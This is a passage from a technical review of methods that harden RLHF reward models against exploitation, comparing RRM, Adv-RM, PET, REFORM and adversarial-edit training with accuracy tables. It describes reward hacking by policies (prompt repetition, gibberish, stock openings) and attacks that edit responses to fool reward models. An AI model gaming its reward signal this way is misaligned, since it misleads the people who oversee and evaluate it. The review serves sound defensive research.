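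Even this estimate may be too favorable, because RM-Bench labels show which answer is correct, not which one people chose. A user who knows little physics might well prefer the longer, wrong answer about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model that learns to rank the correct answer higher would then score better on RM-Bench but predict that user's choice less accurately.

Another flaw in the comparison is that the λ = 0 model was a checkpoint published by Skywork AI, not a run by Hong and colleagues, so differences in training settings could explain some of the changes. They can't explain most of them, because Hong and colleagues ran both the weakest and the strongest penalty themselves, and between those two runs accuracy fell by 5.5 points on easy pairs and 1.8 on normal pairs, and rose by 7.8 on hard pairs.

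### The same shift from other methods

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) produced a similar shift on the same dataset, with five runs each of an ordinary and a modified reward model. They estimated how each training pair affects the model's losses on RM-Bench, then reweighted the training pairs to raise the loss on easy RM-Bench pairs and lower it on hard ones. A finer version set a separate target for each subject. The table compares the changes in accuracy, in points, with those from two other methods. SteerRM, whose figures Wang and colleagues quote, suppresses internal features that respond to Markdown. The method of Xie and colleagues divides each pair's loss by the distance between its two vectors, so subtle pairs count for more.

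| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-to-zero penalty, λ = 0.01 | −6.5 | −1.5 | +7.9 | −0.1 | – |
| New weights | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| New weights, by subject | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 | −4.3 |
| SteerRM | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | +1.6 | – |
| Dividing by distance | −0.8 | +1.1 | +3.0 | +1.1 | +4.1 |

All five methods lost accuracy on easy pairs and gained it on hard ones, but the ratio of gain to loss varied widely. The method of Xie and colleagues gained 3 points on hard pairs and lost less than 1 on easy pairs, and its accuracy on the human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations rose from 57.8% to 58.3%. Setting targets by subject raised the RM-Bench average, which Wang and colleagues had used to tune the weights, but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

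The results by subject suggest two kinds of loss on easy pairs. In chat, the simpler version of the new weights lowered easy accuracy from 90.5% to 65.5%, raised hard accuracy from 29.9% to 65.9%, and raised normal accuracy by a point. The reward model had evidently been getting many easy pairs right because of their style, and losing those did not make it worse at comparing content.

The results were different for safety, where some prompts only sound dangerous, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, and should get a full answer rather than a refusal. On these prompts, easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, and normal accuracy fell by 16.8 points. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. Those pairs train a reward model to penalize needless refusals, but also to prefer longer responses,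 so weights chosen to reduce the reliance on length weakened both preferences.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes a related problem in reward models that combine separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. These models tend to do poorly on RM-Bench's easy and normal pairs. The paper attributes this to the penalty for verbosity, which can outweigh the higher helpfulness rating of a longer, correct response.

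### Policies trained with the penalty

Hong and colleagues also tested whether the penalty makes a reward model harder to exploit, by training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward models from the ArmoRM experiment. The policy's gold score stalled in the second half of training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the penalized one. The penalized model had also been slightly more accurate on familiar data (85.4% against 85.0%), so in this experiment hardening the reward model improved the policy without reducing accuracy.

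For a more realistic test, they used the 8-billion-parameter reward models with the middle penalty, 0.001, because it balanced accuracy on easy and hard pairs. They evaluated the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares each response with one from a reference model. The win rate below is corrected for GPT-4's preference for longer responses.

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Average response length |
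|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2,247 |
| Ordinary reward model | 8.41% | 2,180 |
| Penalized reward model | 9.02% | 1,337 |

In their abstract, Hong and colleagues report a 7% increase in win rate and a 40% reduction in length. The win rate increase is relative, from 8.41% to 9.02%, or 0.6 percentage points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about one percentage point if every comparison counts as a win or a loss, and the two policies may be equally good. The 40% reduction in length is relative to the policy before reinforcement learning, and the reduction is 39% relative to the policy trained with the ordinary reward model.

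The drop in length is far too large to be chance, and it fits the reward model's weaker reliance on style. But the only comparison here is with the published checkpoint, so some of the drop could come from other differences between the two reward models. One is the scale of their scores, which ran from about −11 to −5 during training with the checkpoint and from about −1 to 1 with the penalized model. Hong and colleagues used the same β for both, and smaller scores make the KL penalty relatively stronger. A stronger penalty would keep the policy closer to its starting point, where response length averaged 2,247, so the difference in scale is unlikely to explain why responses became so much shorter.

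## Training the reward model against an optimizing policy

The sum-to-zero penalty is applied to responses already in the training data, but the reward model's errors matter most on the new responses that the policy ends up producing. Three methods target those responses. RRM uses responses from other prompts, Adv-RM trains a second policy to find responses that the reward model overrates, and PET lowers the scores of the responses that best-of-n sampling selects. RRM and Adv-RM raised average accuracy on RewardBench, though not on every part of it. PET's developers published no accuracy figures.

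### Responses borrowed from other prompts

A policy gains most from a feature that raises the reward model's score on any prompt. Bold type, bullet points and stock openings such as "Sure, here is the response:" may do this. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried to make reward models ignore all such features without listing them first.

RRM adds training pairs that combine responses to different prompts. For example, one person might ask for a pancake recipe and another might ask about tax deadlines, and the preferred tax answer might have bold headings. RRM pairs that answer with a plain recipe under the pancake request and labels the recipe as better. The recipe gets this label even if it lost its original comparison, on the assumption that any response to the right prompt is acceptable. If neither response fits the prompt, the label is a tie. Bold headings then appear more often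 in losing responses than before, so they predict the label less well. Singhal and colleagues had used similar pairs to counter length bias, but RRM creates 14 new pairs for each original one.

Most of the new pairs are too easy to teach a reward model much, so Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Adding these expanded the training data from 700,000 to 2.4 million pairs. The longer response won in about 60% of the original pairs and closer to half of the expanded set.

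Both the ordinary and the hardened reward model started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They read two responses together and predict which is better, instead of scoring each one separately. Their accuracy on RewardBench was:

| Part of RewardBench | Number of pairs | Ordinary | RRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 97.77 | 96.51 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 51.54 | 65.57 |
| Safety | 740 | 78.54 | 83.90 |
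| Reasoning | 1,431 | 94.58 | 90.62 |
| Average of the four parts | | 80.61 | 84.15 |

The average weights each part equally. Weighting the parts by number of pairs would reduce the gain from 3.5 points to about 1.4, because Reasoning has almost half of the pairs and its score fell by 4 points.

Liu and colleagues suggest that math and code depend less on features unrelated to the prompt. That would explain why the Reasoning score didn't improve, but not why it fell. Part of the reason may be the boxed answers that Wu and colleagues found in RewardBench's correct math solutions. A general preference for boxes helps on this benchmark, and training with borrowed responses discourages it. RewardBench gives math and code equal weight in the Reasoning score, so if the whole loss came from the math pairs, accuracy on them dropped by about 8 points. Boxes were worth 11 points for one Skywork model,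 so losing this preference could explain the whole drop. The reward model may also have had less practice at checking solutions, since fewer than a third of its training pairs were original. Separate results for math and code would help decide between these explanations.

The hardened model was better at selecting responses. With best-of-64 sampling, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%, and the average response shrank from 2,992 to 1,770 characters. Without length control, the win rate rose only from 57.6% to 63.0%.

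Liu and colleagues also used the reward models to label pairs of responses, then trained policies on those pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which does not require running reinforcement learning. The length-controlled win rate was 33.5% with the ordinary reward model, 52.5% with RRM and 48.3% with ODIN, which targets only length. Much of RRM's benefit may therefore come from reducing length bias.

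### A policy that searches for overrated responses

RRM can only use existing responses. Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, trains a policy to write new ones that the reward model overrates. To detect overrating without asking a person, Adv-RM uses a second reward model. If the two models make different mistakes, the first has probably overrated any response that it rates highly and the second rates very poorly.

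The adversarial policy learns by reinforcement learning. For a response y to a prompt x, its reward is

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) is above the threshold T(x)

where R₁ is the reward model under attack and R₂ is the second one, both on the same scale. The threshold is the average score that R₁ gives to ordinary responses to the same prompt. Below it, the policy gets a much lower reward, which still rises with R₁ so that the policy can find its way up.

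Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10, a response with scores of 2 and 1 earns −8, while one with scores of 0.5 and −3 earns 30.5. The policy is therefore rewarded for responses that score very low on the second model and slightly higher than usual on the first. Both the unequal weights and the threshold were necessary. In an experiment with a gold reward model, 93% of the attacks met a strict standard, which required a gold score in roughly the bottom 5% of ordinary responses. The rate fell to 16% when the two reward models had equal weight, and to zero without the threshold.

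The attack also worked on three large public reward models, and it found a different weakness in each:

| Reward model | Attacks that human annotators confirmed | Example of an overrated response |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | repeats the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | has gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | has no punctuation |

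For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues trained ordinary policies for three times as long as was useful. Annotators confirmed only 18% to 24% of the attacks from these policies, whose responses were often good apart from small quirks such as too much formatting. Adv-RM thus finds much worse responses than ordinary overoptimization does, including some that ordinary policies may never produce.

To harden the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues kept the adversarial responses on which the two reward models disagreed unusually strongly. They paired each one with an ordinary response that scored above average and labeled the adversarial response as rejected. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the human comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

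### Accuracy after two rounds

The main test used 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on a version of HelpSteer2 in which people compared responses directly. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench.

| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.21 | 96.09 |
| Chat Hard | 61.18 | 64.04 |
| Safety | 85.41 | 85.14 |
| Reasoning | 89.38 | 90.70 |
| Average of the four parts | 83.29 | 83.99 |

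The loss on Chat is four pairs and the gain on Chat Hard is 13, so chance could explain both. Like RRM, Adv-RM gained on Chat Hard and lost slightly on Chat, but the two methods' scores changed in opposite directions on Safety and Reasoning.

Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose which checkpoint of each reward model to keep, which makes the comparison less informative. They checked accuracy every ten training steps and could pick a favorable checkpoint for either model. This probably inflates both averages by a similar amount, so it doesn't necessarily explain the 0.7-point gain. But if adversarial pairs had lowered accuracy at most checkpoints, this method would have tended to pick one where they hadn't. A separate test set would have avoided the problem.

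Accuracy could plausibly hold up, though, because the adversarial pairs mostly teach a reward model to reject text that hardly ever appears in RewardBench or in human comparisons. Unlearning a preference for gibberish doesn't reduce accuracy if that preference never helped predict what people chose.

The method is also unlikely to remove features that do help predict human preferences. If both reward models learned from the same labels that people like long or flattering answers, both will overrate such answers, and the adversarial policy is not rewarded for writing them. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM misses flaws that all its reward models share. These flaws are the most likely to come from the human labels, and they are the ones whose removal would be expected to lower preference accuracy.

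Hardening made policy training more stable. With the hardened reward model, reinforcement learning kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps, as judged by two language models and a larger reward model on responses to 128 held-out prompts. In the experiment with a gold reward model, the policy's peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality fell less afterwards. RRM did well in the same tests, but training was less stable than with Adv-RM.

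Achieving this stability tripled the computing time. Ordinary training took 224 hours of A100 GPU time, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of Adv-RM added 192 hours for the adversarial policy and 32 for a new reward model, so two rounds brought the total to 672.

In the gold-model experiment, the final policy was best when the reward model was trained on about 1,000 adversarial pairs, and adding more made the policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the adversarial responses are too similar, so a reward model trained on too many of them overfits. They measured only the policy's quality as the number of pairs increased, so how RewardBench accuracy changed is unknown.

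### When an unusual response is not a bad one

Adv-RM labels its adversarial responses as bad without human review. Bukharin and colleagues justify this by arguing that a response very different from the training data is also very different from the expert responses in that data, and so is probably poor.

They tested part of this assumption. For ordinary responses, the second model's disagreement with the first had almost no correlation with the gold score (−0.05). For responses from the adversarial policy, the correlation was −0.70. Strong disagreement is thus a fairly good sign of low quality, but mild disagreement isn't, so it makes sense that the filter on the training pairs keeps only cases of unusually strong disagreement.

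Some labels may still be wrong. In about a fifth of the attacks on the 340-billion-parameter model, annotators preferred the adversarial response or saw no difference. At that rate, about 200 of every 1,000 training pairs would teach the reward model to reject a response at least as good as the alternative. The rate for the smaller reward models could be higher or lower.

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) instead assume that a policy trained on people's preferences will write good responses and that one trained on the same preferences reversed will write bad ones. At each step, their method, REFORM, steers the good policy towards those of its most likely tokens that lower the reward model's score, and the bad policy towards those that raise it. It keeps the responses that reverse a ranking and adds them to the training data with the labels corrected.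 The data then include good responses that the reward model underrated as well as bad ones that it overrated.

Pathmanathan and Huang measured accuracy on human comparisons kept out of training, which tests agreement with people more directly than RewardBench does. After hardening, accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. They used only 512 pairs from each, so the losses are about three and nine pairs. The hardened models were more robust on average across four changes another language model made to the responses, which were padding them and repeating, misspelling or capitalizing harmful words, but they did slightly worse on capitalization.

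### Retraining on the exploits that a policy found

An adversarial policy may find flaws that an ordinary policy would never exploit. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) instead trained an ordinary policy and collected the patterns that emerged in its replies. The policy acted as a counselor in conversations with patients, and its reward model was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. By the end of training, about 60% of the policy's replies began with "Okay". Other patterns included asking several questions at once and ending with a choice between two options.

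A language model identified 20 such habits during training. Baldo and colleagues then built about 15,000 new pairs and added them to the reward model's original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, the preferred reply had none of the habits and scored in the top quarter, while the rejected reply to the same conversation had at least one.

Accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. But a policy trained on the new reward model exploited it too, and most of the habits the policy developed were new. The policy's score kept rising while its results on MindEval, a separate test of mental health conversations, first improved and then declined.

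Retraining on many adversarial pairs therefore doesn't have to reduce agreement with experts. The same experiment also shows why stable accuracy can be misleading. A reward model that has unlearned 20 habits may be almost as easy to exploit as before, and its accuracy would then have little reason to change. Adv-RM's attack stopped working after two rounds, but the new exploits suggest that other flaws may have remained, since the attack only finds responses on which two reward models disagree.

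### Pessimism as part of the training objective

Developers can also combine searching and retraining in one objective instead of alternating between them. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) set up a game that trains the policy to raise its score and the reward model to widen the score gap between high-quality reference responses and the policy's own.

PET, short for pessimistic fine-tuning, starts from an ordinary reward model and makes it more pessimistic. Pessimism here means, as *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) puts it, assigning a lower reward where the reward model is uncertain. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, define the objective as

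min over r, max over π: [V(π) − V(π₀)] + c × L(r)

Here r is the reward model, and V(π) is the average score it gives to the responses of policy π. The reference policy π₀ imitates the responses in the dataset, and L(r) is the prediction loss on human preferences. Training pushes the policy to score as far above the reference policy as possible, and pushes the reward model to keep that lead small while still predicting which responses people chose. The coefficient c, which the paper calls β, sets the weight of the prediction loss. A very large c would produce an ordinary reward model, and if c were zero, the preference loss would have no effect.

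A game like this is usually hard to train because each side keeps changing. Xu and colleagues simplify it by considering only best-of-n sampling policies. The best such policy against a given reward model is the one that uses that reward model to select responses, so they don't need to train a second network. At each step, PET samples 64 responses to a prompt and finds the one with the highest score. It then adjusts the reward model to reduce that response's lead over a reference response while keeping the prediction loss low on a batch of human comparisons.

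Xu and colleagues set c to 10. If L is the average loss per pair, a 0.1 increase in loss offsets a 1-point reduction in the policy's lead. Suppose an adjustment lowers the lead by 1 point and raises the loss from 0.55 to 0.60. The objective falls by a net 0.5, so training favors the adjustment, even though the probability given to the human choice drops from 58% to 55% on a pair with that loss. If the loss had risen to 0.70, the objective would have risen by 0.5, and training would not have favored the adjustment.

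Making a reward model harder to exploit doesn't always reduce its agreement with human preferences. Human comparisons provide little evidence about responses unlike any in the data, so a reward model can often lower the scores of such responses without predicting the comparisons any worse. Xu and colleagues show that an exact solution to the objective gives the best-of-n policy the smallest lead of any reward model that fits the data at least as well. Accuracy suffers only if the selected responses resemble ones that people liked. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the adversary manipulates the same features that predict the labels.

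They also prove that the resulting policy is nearly as good as any best-of-n policy whose responses the data cover well, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√N for N comparisons. The proof assumes that one of the possible reward models is exactly right. The bound on the gap also includes a factor of (1 + e^R)², where scores range from −R to R. With R = 5 and 100,000 comparisons, the bound is larger than the whole range of scores, so the theorem is little evidence of how well PET works in practice.

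### Results with and without a KL penalty

The main experiments used models with 1 billion parameters and TL;DR, a dataset of online posts and their summaries. A larger language model, Qwen2.5-32B, compared each generated summary with one written by a person. The table shows how often the generated summary won under best-of-n sampling.

| Reward model | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
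| Ordinary | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
| After PET | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |

At n = 64, PET raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. Both reward models chose among samples from the same starting policy, so PET seems to have made the reward model better at ranking fairly ordinary summaries, at least according to the judge. The usual explanation, that PET prevented overoptimization, is less likely because the ordinary reward model's win rate was still rising at n = 128.

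Reinforcement learning is a harder test, because the policy can move much further from its starting point. Xu and colleagues trained policies with and without a KL penalty:

| Reward model | Win rate with penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| After PET | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the penalty, the policy trained with the ordinary reward model did very poorly, while the policy trained with PET did well even though it had moved far from the starting model. PET made this reward model harder to exploit.

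The best results of the two reward models are almost the same, 40.8% and 40.2%. In a direct comparison, however, the judge preferred the PET policy without a penalty to the ordinary policy with a penalty 57.2% of the time.

The results with the KL penalty are less favorable to PET. Both policies stayed fairly close to the starting model, and the one trained with the PET reward model was about 4 points worse. Xu and colleagues attribute this to PET and the KL penalty being too cautious together. But the PET policy moved slightly further from the starting model than the ordinary one, so the penalty didn't hold it back more. PET may instead have made the reward model less accurate about familiar responses, which would contradict the best-of-n results.

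Xu and colleagues do not report preference accuracy before or after fine-tuning, which would help to settle this. They state in an appendix that the prediction loss is as low as the original reward model's, but give no figure or result on held-out pairs. PET is the only method here with an explicit setting, c, for the tradeoff, and its developers tested only one value. Training with several values of c and plotting held-out accuracy against the policy's quality would show how much accuracy, if any, is lost with each gain in robustness.

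### Over-pessimism

A reward model can also become over-pessimistic, meaning that it undervalues good but unfamiliar responses, which discourages a policy from producing them. Suppose every summary in the preference data retells a post in order, and a policy starts producing summaries that open with the writer's question, which readers find more useful. The reward model has been trained on no comparisons that support this change. If PET lowers the scores of these summaries because the policy selects them, the policy will go back to retelling the post in order.

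Preference accuracy on familiar pairs would not reveal the mistake, because none of these pairs contains a summary that starts with the question. A hardened reward model can therefore keep its accuracy on these pairs while matching human preferences less often on the responses a better policy would write.

The experiments give only indirect evidence of how common this is. PET's policy did well at a KL divergence of 114, so its reward model can't have given low scores to everything unfamiliar. Xu and colleagues take this result as a sign that the KL penalty is itself too pessimistic, since it would have ruled out that policy. In Adv-RM's training pairs, the ordinary response always wins over the unusual one, so a reward model could learn to score unusual responses lower in general. That might be another reason why using more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policy worse. REFORM should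 be less prone to this problem because it also adds pairs in which an underrated good response wins.

Developers can also make the policy's training more cautious without changing the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) presents SignCert-PO, which gives a response less weight in the policy update when a small change to the reward model's final layer would switch the update between encouraging and discouraging that response.

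A test for over-pessimism would need to pair good responses from a source missing from the training data with mediocre responses of a familiar kind. Testing only on new sources, as Hong and colleagues did with the sum-to-zero penalty, isn't enough because both responses in each pair are unfamiliar. A reward model that took two points off every unfamiliar response would still rank them correctly.

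## Adversarial training at increasing strength

PET's developers tested only one strength. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) trained reward models against several kinds of attack, at three strengths each, and measured accuracy at every strength. Some attacks became far less successful, while accuracy hardly changed.

Most of the results are for reward models that started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They were trained on data from two preference datasets, HelpSteer3 and a Skywork collection.

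### Attacks that edit a response

Whereas Adv-RM generates new responses, Tamber and colleagues alter existing ones, in four ways:

- Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- Gradient-guided swaps replace tokens with others that should raise the score most, according to the reward model's own gradients. The attacker needs access to the model's weights.
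- Plausible substitutions replace words with others that a separate language model expects in that context, so the text stays more readable.
- Inserted sentences come from Wikipedia or other web pages and have nothing to do with the response.

In the first three, the attacker edits a rejected response from RewardBench 2 until it outscores the preferred one. The attacker has up to 512 steps, each of which tests 256 variants and keeps the best 16. The test covers 100 prompts with three rejected responses each, all of which the reward models ranked correctly before the attack. An inserted sentence counts as a success if it raises the score of the preferred response at all.

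The success rates depend heavily on how hard the attacker searches. Tamber and colleagues also trained search models, which score how relevant a passage is to a query. Simple edits fooled one of these models 72% of the time before hardening and 9% afterwards. When the attacker tested up to 16 times as many variants, the rates were nearly 100% before hardening and 78% afterwards.

### A penalty on rising scores

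To harden a reward model, Tamber and colleagues make one small alteration to each training response and add this term to the usual loss:

w × max(0, r(x, ỹ) − r(x, y))²

Here y is the original response, ỹ is the altered one, and w is the strength of the penalty. If the original scores 1.0 and the altered version scores 1.3, the term is 0.09w. If the altered version scores 0.6, the term is zero. The paraphrase penalty of Wu and colleagues instead applies to a difference in either direction.

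This one-sided penalty should be less likely to reduce accuracy than many other forms of hardening. Unlike extra length, a typo or an unrelated sentence almost never improves a response, so people would usually agree that the altered version shouldn't score higher.

Two other methods use different terms. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the closest equivalent to adversarial training for images, shifts the numbers that represent each token by up to a distance ε in the direction that raises the loss, then trains on both the shifted and original versions. The other method uses a paraphrase penalty like that of Wu and colleagues. A combined method uses everything except the paraphrase penalty.

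### Results at medium strength

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the 3-billion-parameter models. Accuracy is the average of the scores on RewardBench 2 and on the human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations.

| Trained against | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible substitutions | Inserted sentences | Clean loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
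| Nothing (ordinary model) | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 | 0.184 | 63.3 |
| Simple edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 | 0.174 | 63.0 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 | 0.176 | 63.2 |
| PGD | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 | 0.174 | 63.3 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 | 0.173 | 63.4 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.23 | 0.171 | 62.7 |
| Combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 | 0.177 | 62.9 |

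Every method lowered clean loss by 4% to 7%. Accuracy changed by −0.6 to +0.1 points, which could easily be chance, since the standard error on RewardBench 2 alone is about one point.

Protection carried over only partly from one attack to another. Training against gradient-guided swaps also helped against simple edits, but training against either did little to stop inserted sentences. PGD training helped little against any attack. At its weakest and strongest settings, inserted sentences succeeded about 4% of the time, more often than against the ordinary model. Training on inserted sentences stopped nearly all attacks of that kind and gave some protection against simple edits. In rerankers, which sort search results, the same training made simple edits and swaps slightly more successful.

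Combined training lowered the success rate of simple edits from 93.3% to 62.7%. The success rate of plausible substitutions fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%, or seven fewer successes in 300 attacks. Substitutions did become harder, as the average number of steps rose from 49 to 83.

Some of these successes may not be reward model errors. In one published example, the rejected response explained how to build a program that generates racial slurs. After the attack, its final steps included statements that such content was dangerous and that generating it was illegal. A person might also rate this version above the original, though presumably not above the refusal it outscored. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that small score increases after a single substitution may be legitimate.

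### Strengths chosen by clean loss

The lower clean loss is weaker evidence than it seems, because Tamber and colleagues used clean loss to choose the training strengths. Medium was the strength with the lowest clean loss, and the weak and strong settings had to have a higher loss than medium but a lower one than the ordinary model. All 15 hardened 3-billion-parameter models (five methods at three strengths) had a lower clean loss than the ordinary one, but this rule would have produced that result even if stronger training did reduce agreement with the labels.

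The choice did not depend on benchmark accuracy, so a tradeoff was more likely to appear in that measure. The table shows results for two of the methods at increasing strength, along with the success rate of the attack each one trains against.

| Strength | Simple edits: attack success | Clean loss | Accuracy | Guided swaps: attack success | Clean loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 0.184 | 63.3 | 95.3 | 0.184 | 63.3 |
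| Weak | 87.3 | 0.176 | 62.7 | 93.7 | 0.178 | 62.7 |
| Medium | 67.0 | 0.174 | 63.0 | 68.3 | 0.176 | 63.2 |
| Strong | 29.7 | 0.182 | 63.6 | 42.0 | 0.179 | 62.8 |

From the weak to the strong setting, the success rate of simple edits fell by 58 points while accuracy rose by about one point. If resisting these edits had required the reward model to give up useful information, accuracy should have fallen as the penalty increased. But by the strong setting, clean loss had risen almost back to the ordinary model's level. A stronger penalty would probably have raised it further, and accuracy might then have fallen too.

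Most of the drop in clean loss had already appeared at the weak setting for simple edits, where w was 1/128, compared with 32 at the strong setting. A penalty that small barely protected the reward model. Perhaps almost any extra term in the loss lowers clean loss a little, or the ordinary model's training run happened to go slightly worse than usual. The setup otherwise favored the ordinary model, since Tamber and colleagues tuned the learning rate for it.

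The results on human votes alone look slightly less favorable than the averages. The ordinary model matched 61.3% of votes. Of the 15 hardened models, 11 matched fewer, three matched more and one matched the same share. Agreement fell by 0.2 points on average, even though clean loss had improved in all 15. A drop this small may well be chance, but it shows that lower clean loss on the developers' own pairs doesn't guarantee better agreement with other people's votes.

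An average score can also hide a larger drop on a single test set. After the strongest PGD training, one of the search models had a slightly higher clean loss, up from 0.879 to 0.883, while its average score over 12 test sets rose from 57.0 to 57.3. Its score on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, fell from 51.6 to 42.5, but gains on other sets, such as fact-checking, made up for the drop.

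### Policies trained on the strongest reward model

Tamber and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter reward models with the combined method and used them in reinforcement learning. They reused the strengths they had chosen for the smaller models, so they did not require the larger models' clean loss to stay below the baseline. The table includes both model sizes.

| Reward model | Clean loss | RewardBench 2 | Human votes | Average accuracy |
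|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, ordinary | 0.184 | 65.3 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| 3B, combined, medium | 0.177 | 65.1 | 60.7 | 62.9 |
| 3B, combined, strong | 0.182 | 64.4 | 61.4 | 62.9 |
| 8B, ordinary | 0.157 | 70.3 | 63.4 | 66.9 |
| 8B, combined, medium | 0.154 | 71.4 | 64.2 | 67.8 |
| 8B, combined, strong | 0.158 | 70.3 | 63.9 | 67.1 |

The strong 8B model is the only one in the table with a higher clean loss than its ordinary counterpart. If clean loss determined how useful a reward model is, the strong model would have produced a slightly worse policy than the ordinary model, and the medium model would have produced the best one.

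To test this, Tamber and colleagues trained policies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two sizes of KL penalty. They rescaled each reward model's scores by their average and spread on the starting model's responses. This made the KL penalty comparable across reward models, unlike in Hong and colleagues' experiment. The language model Gemini 3 Flash then compared the policies' responses to 1,774 prompts. It scored each pair of responses from −2 to 2, with positive scores favoring the first policy in the table. The percentages show how often the first policy won and lost, and the rest were ties.

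| Comparison | β = 0.01: wins / losses | Score | β = 0.02: wins / losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model vs. starting model | 55.5 / 39.2 | +0.29 | 52.5 / 40.3 | +0.21 |
| Medium vs. starting model | 57.5 / 38.4 | +0.34 | 55.4 / 37.4 | +0.32 |
| Strong vs. starting model | 57.7 / 37.3 | +0.34 | 55.1 / 37.1 | +0.32 |
| Medium vs. ordinary reward model | 46.3 / 42.6 | +0.07 | 46.1 / 39.9 | +0.10 |
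| Strong vs. ordinary reward model | 46.5 / 42.5 | +0.07 | 45.8 / 38.9 | +0.10 |
| Medium vs. strong | 45.6 / 43.4 | +0.04 | 42.1 / 43.2 | −0.02 |

Policies trained with the strong reward model beat those trained with the ordinary one and did about as well as those trained with the medium one. All the differences were statistically significant except those between medium and strong. Tamber and colleagues conclude that robustness has benefits that accuracy and clean loss don't capture.

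The results support this only modestly. The strong model's clean loss was less than 1% above the ordinary model's, and its accuracy was the same on RewardBench 2 and half a point higher on human votes. Hardening therefore didn't measurably reduce its accuracy, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a robust reward model would still train better policies after losing several points. The comparison with the medium model is more informative, because the medium model was about a point more accurate than the strong model on RewardBench 2 and the extra accuracy made no visible difference to the policy.

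The advantage over the ordinary reward model is also small, at most a tenth of a point on a scale from −2 to 2. The significance tests account for chance differences between prompts but not between training runs. Tamber and colleagues did not correct the scores for response length, so the judge could have scored some answers higher because they were longer.

It is less clear that the policies improved because the reward models were harder to exploit. The policies trained on hardened reward models did stay closer to the starting model, as they would if they had exploited fewer errors. But the policy trained on the ordinary reward model also beat the starting model by a wide margin, so this training may not have gone far enough for overoptimization to do much damage. If the benefit came from preventing exploitation, it should also have been larger under the weaker KL penalty, which gives the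 policy more freedom to exploit errors, but it was slightly larger under the stronger penalty by the judge's scores. Training the policies for several times as long, as Bukharin and colleagues did with Adv-RM, would be a better test.

### Size and robustness in Skywork-Reward-V2

A reward model can also become more accurate through better data or a larger starting model. Tamber and colleagues tested whether this also makes it more robust by attacking three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which as far as they know had no adversarial training. Liu and colleagues, who developed the models, report that they trained them on 26 million preference pairs and that the larger models are more accurate. On RewardBench 2, the 1-billion-parameter model scores 64.3%, the 3-billion-parameter model scores 74.7%, and the 8-billion-parameter model scores higher still.

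| Reward model | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible substitutions | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1B | 86.0 | 86.3 | 95.0 | 0.46 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 57.3 | 68.3 | 89.7 | 0.56 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 84.0 | 88.0 | 93.7 | 2.01 |

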